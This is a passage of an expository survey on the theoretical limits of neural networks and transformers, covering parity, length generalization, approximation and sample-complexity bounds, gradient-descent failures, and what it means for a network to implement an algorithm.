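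Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer is not enough to compute parity, even with arbitrary real weights and position vectors that depend on n. In one layer, each number a head returns is a ratio of two affine functions of the input bits. The label then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree. For a random string, only about √n of the n possible bit flips change such a label, up to powers of log n, whereas all of them change parity.

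This also rules out approximate success. Suppose a one-layer transformer correctly labels all but a fraction ε of the strings of length n. If we flip one bit of a random string, the transformer labels both the old and new strings correctly with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and in that case its label changes. On average, then, at least (1 − 2ε)n of the n possible flips change its label. But only about √n of them actually do, so ε must approach ½ as n grows, and the transformer does little better than guessing on long inputs.

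### Nearby weights and longer inputs

A transformer that computes parity exactly can stop approximating it after a slight change to its weights. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) consider a wide transformer with bounded position vectors that returns 1 or −1 according to parity. They prove that a random change to all its weights, however small, produces an average squared change in the output of nearly 1 on long enough inputs, about the same as replacing every output with 0. Functions that depend less on individual bits, such as whether most bits are ones, do not make this loss of accuracy unavoidable.

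They also measured the effect in transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the output became steadily more sensitive to changes in the weights as the inputs got longer. This sensitivity was far lower for three less sensitive functions, and it hardly changed with length. The theorem concerns very long inputs, so this agreement at short lengths is useful evidence.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study when transformers that fit a function on short inputs also compute it on longer ones. For each n, an idealized procedure finds a transformer that fits all inputs up to length n/2 exactly while keeping its weights and other measures of complexity small. They prove that, for large n, these transformers have bounded complexity and are guaranteed to be correct up to length n if and only if a single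 "limit transformer" computes the function at all lengths. A limit transformer may use position only through repeating patterns and distances between nearby symbols.

*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that, for any fixed length, one can construct a transformer that copies all strings of that length. But Huang and colleagues show that in a limit transformer, all the information from the first half of an input that is needed to process the second half fits into a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That is too few bits to encode an arbitrary long string, so no limit transformer can copy all strings of every length.

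Limit transformers can run every program in C-RASP, a small programming language that counts symbols and compares the counts. A C-RASP program can test whether most symbols in a string are ones. With repeating position patterns, it can also test whether the string's length is even, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of at most 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers handled the longer strings for the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that had a C-RASP program, and failed on the other four. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive account its authors know of, but also reports a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every C-RASP program, how long the training inputs must be.

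### How to read "transformers cannot compute X"

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists the choices on which such results depend, including the kind of attention, the position vectors, the number of layers, the precision and whether the model may write intermediate steps. Whether a transformer can compute parity depends on these choices.

Whether a transformer can compute X depends first on what counts as computing it. The goal might be a correct label, a probability on the right side of ½ or a probability close to 1, and a proof that rules out the last may not rule out the first two.

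The claim should also state which input lengths it covers and whether the transformer may change with length. Many theorems concern a family with a separate transformer for each length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* contrasts these with "fully uniform" families, in which one description applies to every length. An impossibility result for one fixed transformer does not rule out a larger one for every length used in practice.

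Whether a transformer can compute a function can depend on its numerical precision. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that transformers with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per number stay within the circuit class AC⁰, even if their width grows polynomially with the input length n. Circuits in this class have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they cannot compute parity. If the number of bits grows with log n, transformers can compute some functions outside AC⁰. An average such as k/n needs about log₂ n bits to distinguish neighbouring values of k.

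A model that writes intermediate steps can compute parity from two symbols at a time instead of all n. For the string 1011, it can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, computing each from the previous one and the next bit. Attention still has to find those two symbols in a growing sequence. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that softmax transformers with intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Its transformers multiply attention scores by log n and may use step activations, which ReLU networks can approximate as closely as necessary at any finite length.

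A transformer can also get exact results from approximate computation by writing out its intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces hard attention in transformers with softmax, keeping the error small enough that the model writes the same tokens. Choosing a token removes the error, so it does not build up from one step to the next.

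The table lists the results for parity when the transformer's depth and weights are fixed and it must handle inputs of every length. Only the last row allows intermediate steps.

| Transformer | What counts as success | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to one item (Hahn) | Correct label | No |
| Softmax, bounded position vectors, Lipschitz layers (Hahn) | Probability close to the target | No |
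| Two softmax layers, positions i/n (Chiang and Cholak) | Probability on the correct side of ½ | Yes |
| One softmax layer (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | Correct most probable token | No |
| Four softmax layers, growing position vectors (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | Correct most probable token | Yes |
| Softmax with scores multiplied by log n, written steps (*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*) | Correct final token | Yes |

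## From "a network exists" to "a trained network does it"

People draw two opposite arguments from theorems about approximation and exact representation, and both leave out premises. One is that neural networks can learn any task because they can approximate any continuous function. The other is that networks cannot do some tasks because those tasks require functions outside the class that networks can represent exactly.

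Written out in full, the optimistic argument is:

1. For every continuous function and every tolerance, some network lies within that tolerance.
2. Some network of feasible size does so.
3. A feasible algorithm can find its weights.
4. A feasible amount of data contains enough information to find them.
5. Therefore, a trained network can do any task that amounts to computing a continuous function.

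The universal approximation theorem proves only the first premise. Each of the next three is false for some continuous functions, though all three can hold for a particular task.

### How large the network must be

Suppose the target functions have d inputs between 0 and 1, and their derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in size. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that if a method approximates all these targets within ε, and its parameters depend continuously on the target, it needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters. With ten inputs, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10¹⁰ parameters, up to a constant factor.

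For r = 1, a short proof shows where the exponent comes from. We cut the ten-dimensional cube into five slices in each direction, which gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) small cubes. In the middle of each, we place a bump that rises or falls by at most 0.1, with slopes no greater than 1. We can choose the heights independently, so the possible lists of heights form a box with about 9.8 million dimensions.

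Suppose a network has fewer parameters than that. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of such a box into a space of lower dimension than the box sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. So some target f, with at least one bump of full height, gets the same parameters as −f, and therefore the same network. At the top of that bump, f and −f differ by 0.2, so the network misses one of them by at least 0.1.

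This proof shows that 9.8 million parameters are enough. The formula gives ten billion because it leaves out a constant factor of 2¹⁰. Networks of either size are feasible, but the parameter count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, the same proof requires 5¹⁰⁰ parameters, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

*Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) points out that without the continuity assumption, a single parameter could be enough in principle, because a curve can pass arbitrarily close to every target. This is useless in practice because a tiny change in the parameter changes the function completely. Deep ReLU networks of fixed width are a less extreme case. They need only about ε^(−d/(2r)) parameters (10⁵ in the example with ten inputs), but their weights must sometimes jump when the target changes slightly.

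Plain gradient descent satisfies the assumption if the activation is smooth and the starting weights and number of steps are fixed. The weights it produces then depend continuously on the data, so the bound applies. If we instead run it from several starting points and keep the best result, a small change in the data can change which run we keep. The weights can then jump, and the bound no longer applies.

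Even without continuity, the number of inputs stays in the exponent. At Nagler's optimal rate for ReLU networks with bounded weights, an error of 0.1 on targets with 100 inputs and slopes of at most 1 requires a width times depth of about 10⁵⁰, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the number of inputs.

### Targets that need far fewer parameters

All these bounds concern the worst target in a very large class. Smaller classes can avoid exponential growth.

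Barron proved in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer of N sigmoidal neurons can achieve a mean error (p = 2) of order C/√N, where C measures how much the target varies at high frequencies. The exponent of N does not depend on the number of inputs. The error shrinks at this rate because the target is a weighted average of infinitely many waves, and an average of N waves chosen at random typically misses it by an amount proportional to 1/√N, as in an opinion poll of N people. But for some families of functions, C grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

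Other targets are easy because they consist of simple parts. Suppose a function of 16 inputs works like a knockout tournament, in which 15 functions of two inputs combine the values in pairs over four rounds. Assume all values stay between 0 and 1, and no function's output changes by more than the larger change in its two inputs. If we store each function as a table on a 20 × 20 grid, its error is at most 0.025, and the errors of the four rounds add up to at most 0.1. The tables contain 6,000 numbers, while an arbitrary function of 16 inputs with slopes of at most 1 could require 5¹⁶ parameters, or about 150 billion, by the bump argument.

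Similarly, if a small circuit computes a function of bits, so does a small ReLU network, so the second premise holds for every task with a small enough circuit. Nobody has a complete description of the functions behind tasks such as recognizing images, but trained networks succeed on inputs with thousands of numbers. This is evidence that these functions have a helpful structure, because no network could approximate arbitrary functions of so many inputs.

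### Good networks that no algorithm can compute

A scanner often takes fewer measurements than there are unknown numbers in the image. One standard way to recover the image is to look for a solution that roughly fits the measurements and whose entries have a small total size. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen study networks meant to return such solutions. They prove that suitable networks exist, but that for every whole number K > 2 there are problems on which no training algorithm can produce a network correct to K digits, and no randomized algorithm can do so with probability above ½.

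For the same problems, some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough for it to do so. A limited amount of data is enough to reach K − 2 digits.

The obstacle is that a computer receives real numbers only as approximations, though it can ask for as many digits as it likes. Here is a small example of how this can make a solution impossible to compute. Given two numbers a and b close to 1, find u and v with

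a·u + b·v = 1

that make |u| + |v| as small as possible. If a is slightly larger than b, the solution is close to (1, 0). If b is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). If both equal 1, every mixture of the two is a solution.

Suppose an algorithm reads more and more digits of a and b and finds only 1.000… for both. It has to answer at some point, because a difference may never appear. Either number could still be larger, and the two possible solutions are about 1.4 apart, so its answer can be wrong by about 0.7. Solved examples do not help if they also contain approximations.

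Colbrook and colleagues also tested their theorem by training two kinds of network on 8,000 examples. On problems constructed for K = 3, the errors were about 0.0026 and 0.0030. Both are below 10⁻² but above 10⁻³, as the theorem predicts, and more precise training data did not reduce them.

The theorem shows that an algorithm cannot always find a good network, even when one exists. We can infer little from this about any particular task, because Colbrook and colleagues constructed the problems to be hard. They also give an algorithm that computes accurate networks under conditions typical of medical scanning. These networks are stable, so small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the image.

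*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that for many simple classification tasks, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

Finding the best weights is different from finding a good function. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimize the training error for a certain shallow architecture, but notes that this result is about weights. It does not rule out an algorithm that finds different weights with nearly the same outputs as the best ones.

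### What gradient descent can and cannot find

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly to reduce the average error. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent can fail even when the deep network being trained could represent the target exactly. Roughly speaking, if no ReLU network with two hidden layers does noticeably better than always answering 0, even with a width exponential in the number of inputs, then gradient descent on a deep network of feasible size makes almost no progress. This condition holds only for targets that are very hard for shallow networks. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube and that training starts from standard random weights.

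Telgarsky's sawtooth with 2⁴⁰ teeth is an example. Each input has the label 1 if the sawtooth is above ½ there and −1 otherwise. A deep network with 82 neurons computes the sawtooth exactly, so its output determines the label.

Suppose we train a deep network to produce these labels, starting from small random outputs. With the loss that Malach and colleagues use, the first change to a weight is proportional in size to the average, over all inputs, of the label times the weight's effect on the output. This effect varies gradually with the input, while the label switches about two trillion times as the input goes from 0 to 1, so neighbouring contributions cancel almost completely. If the effect has Lipschitz bound L, the average is smaller than L divided by four trillion, and the gradient provides almost no information about which way to change the weight.

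Another example is learning the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Malach and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm cannot learn the subset if it uses only approximate averages over the data. But an efficient algorithm can if it examines individual examples. Suppose the three-bit inputs 001, 011 and 110 have the labels 1, 0 and 1. The label of 001 shows that the last bit is in the subset. The label of 011 then shows that the middle bit is too, and the label of 110 shows that the first bit is not. For any number of bits, a few more examples than there are bits are usually enough. The network class and the data are both adequate here, so the obstacle is the training method.

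There are also positive results. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent can train a network with two hidden layers to tell the inside of a ball from the outside. In earlier experiments, networks with one hidden layer did worse on this task even when they had many more weights. The proven result is compatible with the theorem of Malach and colleagues, because two hidden layers are enough to approximate the target.

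The smallest network that can represent a target may not be the easiest to train. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* examines a function of bits that a deep network can compute exactly with exponentially fewer neurons than a shallow one. In simulations, that deep network was much harder to train than the shallow one. Adding a few neurons, mainly in the first hidden layer, made the deep network easier to train, but they were unnecessary when the first layer was designed for the structure of the input.

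Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on random samples of various known functions and measured their accuracy. Even for extremely smooth targets, the networks were typically accurate to no more than four digits. This was also true when they used 64-bit arithmetic and fitted the samples far more closely. Compressed sensing, which here means seeking an approximation with only a few large polynomial coefficients, was reliably accurate to six or seven digits on the same kind of problem.

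Approximation theory could not have predicted this result, since networks can imitate the polynomials. Adcock and Dexter prove that, for a broad class of smooth functions, some architecture and training procedure matches compressed sensing. That procedure imitates polynomials, so it also fails where they fail. On functions with jumps, ordinary trained networks achieved some accuracy and the polynomial method did not. The experiments used one standard setup from 2020, and Adcock and Dexter expected other activations, architectures or loss functions to sometimes do better.

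### How many examples it takes

Even an ideal algorithm needs enough information about the target function f. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, ask how many values f(x₁), …, f(x_m) it takes to reconstruct f if all we know in advance is that small networks approximate it well. They allow any reconstruction method and unlimited computing time.

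The difficulty comes from narrow spikes. With ten inputs, the function

ReLU(1 − M·|x₁ − c₁| − … − M·|x₁₀ − c₁₀|)

is a spike of height 1 at the point c. A ReLU network can compute it with 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. As M grows, the spike gets narrower, so there is always one that avoids every sample. From the samples alone, no method can tell this spike from the zero function, and its error on one of them is at least ½. Without a limit on the weights, then, no number of samples guarantees a uniform error below ½, even for targets that a network with 21 hidden neurons represents exactly.

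If the weights are bounded, narrow spikes have to be lower, and Grohs and Voigtlaender work out how many samples are then necessary. Suppose that for every n, some network with n nonzero weights and at most two hidden layers has a uniform error of at most n^(−α). The best guaranteed error from m samples is then about m^(−β), where

β = (1/d)·α/(1 + α).

For d = 10 and α = 1, β is 1/20. A network with 100 weights can approximate any such target to within 0.01, but guaranteeing that accuracy from samples takes about 10⁴⁰ of them, up to constants. As α grows, β approaches 1/10, so about 10²⁰ samples are necessary however quickly the approximation error falls as weights are added. With unlimited depth, β is 0.

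Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has about nᵈ coefficients, and about that many well-chosen samples are enough to find an approximation of the expected quality.

The gap is much smaller for the mean distance, because missing a narrow spike hardly changes the mean. For p = 2 and large α, some method, not necessarily a practical one, achieves an error close to m^(−1/2) for any number of inputs, so an error of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that the exponent cannot exceed 1/p + 1/d, which is 0.6 for p = 2 and ten inputs, so hardly any improvement is possible. They prove similar limits for networks that map whole functions to functions, such as the initial state of a fluid to its later state, and conclude that these limits come from a lack of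 information, not of expressive power.

These are worst-case guarantees, and knowing more about the target can reduce the number of samples needed. Smoothness helps, but a target with many inputs can still require a very large number. Nagler considers noisy samples of a target with D inputs and smoothness s, and proves that if a ReLU network of suitable size fits n samples almost as well as possible, its average squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)). No method does better in the worst case. With ten inputs and s = 1, reducing the squared error to 0.01 takes about 10¹² samples, up to a constant. The theorem also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal fit, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

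### "The function is outside the class, so networks cannot do the task"

The pessimistic argument assumes that doing the task means computing the target exactly, at every point of a continuous domain. Few tasks require this.

No ReLU network equals x² on all of [0, 1], but the composed-tents network with ten hidden layers of three neurons equals it at every multiple of 1/1024 in that interval. After rescaling, the network gives the exact square of every whole number from 0 to 1,024, so its errors at the fractions in between do not matter if the task is to square only those whole numbers. An error of a millionth also does not matter if the task is to square measurements accurate to three digits. In classification, the scores can be far from their targets as long as the right label has the highest score.

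The argument is stronger when the inputs have no upper limit. No ReLU network can square all whole numbers, even if we round its output, because its graph eventually becomes a straight line. A system that can repeat a step doesn't have this limitation. For example, a program could apply a small network to one digit after another, as people do in written arithmetic.

Long chains of steps leave little room for error. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. For 99% of such chains to be correct, the chance of an error per step must be about one in 100,000. Small numerical errors can also grow, since each application of the tent function g can double an error in its input. After 20 steps, an error of one millionth can grow to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Rounding each result to a digit or a word prevents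 this, and transformers do such rounding when they write out their steps.

Some uses, such as a controller that must never exceed a limit, require a guarantee at every point. This requires a small uniform error but not exact representation, and tests at individual points can establish such an error only with additional information. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, and we know that the gap between network and target changes by at most twice the largest change in any input. If every point is within 0.005 of a tested one in each input, the uniform error exceeds the largest tested error by at most 0.01. This takes 100 tests with one input and 10²⁰ with ten.

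### Learning to be right on every input

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems that reason should meet a stricter standard than good average performance. In ordinary training, the goal is a small average loss over inputs from some distribution. Exact learning, introduced by Angluin in 1988, requires correct answers on all inputs. The paper formulates this as minimizing the largest expected loss at any single input, which equals the largest average loss over all possible input distributions.

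The difference is like that between mean distance and uniform distance. However, exact learning does not require the network to compute the same real-valued function as the target, since only the final answers have to be right.

The two standards differ on the task of deciding which of two 30-bit numbers is larger. A simple rule is to subtract the bits of one number from those of the other, multiply each difference by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), and check the sign of the total. Two random numbers agree in their first 20 bits about once in a million pairs, so a learner that sees a million random pairs gets almost no information about the last ten bits. If it ignores those bits, it makes only about one mistake in two million random pairs, but it has to guess whenever the first 20 bits match.

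György and colleagues prove a more general result for rules that, like this one, compare a weighted sum of bits with a threshold. The learner finds a "statistical shortcut" that works on average but fails on some inputs, unless the learner and the distribution are carefully tailored to the task or the training set is enormous. Their results apply to transformers trained with gradient methods.

They also cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which transformers trained on simple reasoning problems were perfect on new problems from the training distribution but did no better than chance on problems from another distribution. Some setting of the weights would have solved both kinds of problem, so the failure was in learning, and a theorem about representation could not have predicted it.

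György and colleagues go further and attribute the reasoning errors of leading AI systems to statistical training. The evidence for this is weaker, because their examples come from models of 2025 or earlier. They acknowledge that newer models often no longer make the reported errors, though they doubt that the underlying cause has gone. A system can also give exact results with a network that is sometimes wrong, but only where the network's output can be checked reliably. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an AI model's mistakes elsewhere do not affect a proof that has passed.

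### Does universality explain the success of deep learning?

Polynomials and other older methods are universal too, so DeVore and colleagues say that universality "cannot be the main reason" why networks work so well in practice. The older methods have not had the same success with images or language.

Universality also makes it harder to explain why trained networks are usually accurate on new inputs. A class that can approximate every continuous function contains networks that fit the training data but are very wrong elsewhere, such as the network that fits four points of a parabola and gives 502½ at 1½. We need to know why training tends to avoid such networks, which the theorem does not explain.

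Universality matters because it is a minimum requirement. Grohs and Voigtlaender write that deep learning can be efficient only if networks can approximate the target well and a fairly small number of samples is enough to reconstruct it. If the first condition fails, more data or training won't help. Networks with one hidden layer and the activation t² cannot approximate x³ arbitrarily well, and Deep Sets with a code that is too short cannot approximate some functions of sets. Approximation theorems identify such failures before anyone trains a network.

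A network class must be able to approximate the target function, but it does not need to be universal. Engineers often give up universality on purpose. For example, Deep Sets cannot approximate functions that depend on the order of their inputs. This is an advantage when the order is irrelevant, because the network does not have to learn to ignore it.

DeVore and colleagues therefore look for an explanation in efficiency, asking which targets networks can approximate with fewer parameters than other methods. Functions made of simple parts are a plausible answer, but this would explain only why good networks exist. A full explanation must also show why gradient descent finds them from the available data.

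### What it means to say that a network "implements" an algorithm

People sometimes say that a trained network has learned addition, or that it implements a certain algorithm. The first claim is about which function the network computes, and the second is also about how.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. The network with nine hidden layers of three neurons that approximates x² has a graph with 512 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons has the same graph on [0, 1]. The deep network folds the interval repeatedly, while the shallow one adds a bend at each of 512 points. Testing their outputs on that interval cannot distinguish them, so matching an algorithm's output on every input does not show that a network carries out the algorithm's steps.

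In practice, tests cover only a small share of the possible inputs. Suppose a network adds ten-digit numbers correctly, except that it loses a carry that has to pass through six or more places, as in 9,999,999 + 1. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs of digits. The network is therefore wrong on fewer than two random sums in a million, so a test with 10,000 random sums would probably find no mistakes. If it found none, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 0.03% of random sums, but not that it has learned addition.

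György and colleagues report a similar 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues. Transformers learned to simulate simple finite-state machines using shortcuts that worked almost perfectly on inputs like those in training but less reliably on others.

Evidence about the steps has to come from inside the network. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. It had trained on 30% of the possible pairs and answered the rest correctly as well. They found that the network represented each number by sines and cosines, as a position on a circle, and combined these with the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. For inputs a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score that was roughly a sum of terms of the form

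cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of this computation and checked that the network's performance changed as their account predicted.

The network only approximates the cosines, so it implements this algorithm only approximately, but every answer it gives modulo 113 can still be exactly right. With k = 1 alone, exact cosines would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers a score of about 0.9985, so an error smaller than 0.0007 in each score would not change the answer. Using several values of k widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the correct one for one value usually does not for another.

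We can check the exact statement for this network by testing all 12,769 pairs. Ten-digit addition has 10²⁰ pairs, which is too many to test. To show that a network adds all of them correctly, we would have to prove from its weights that the error at each step is always smaller than the gap between the right result and the next-best one.
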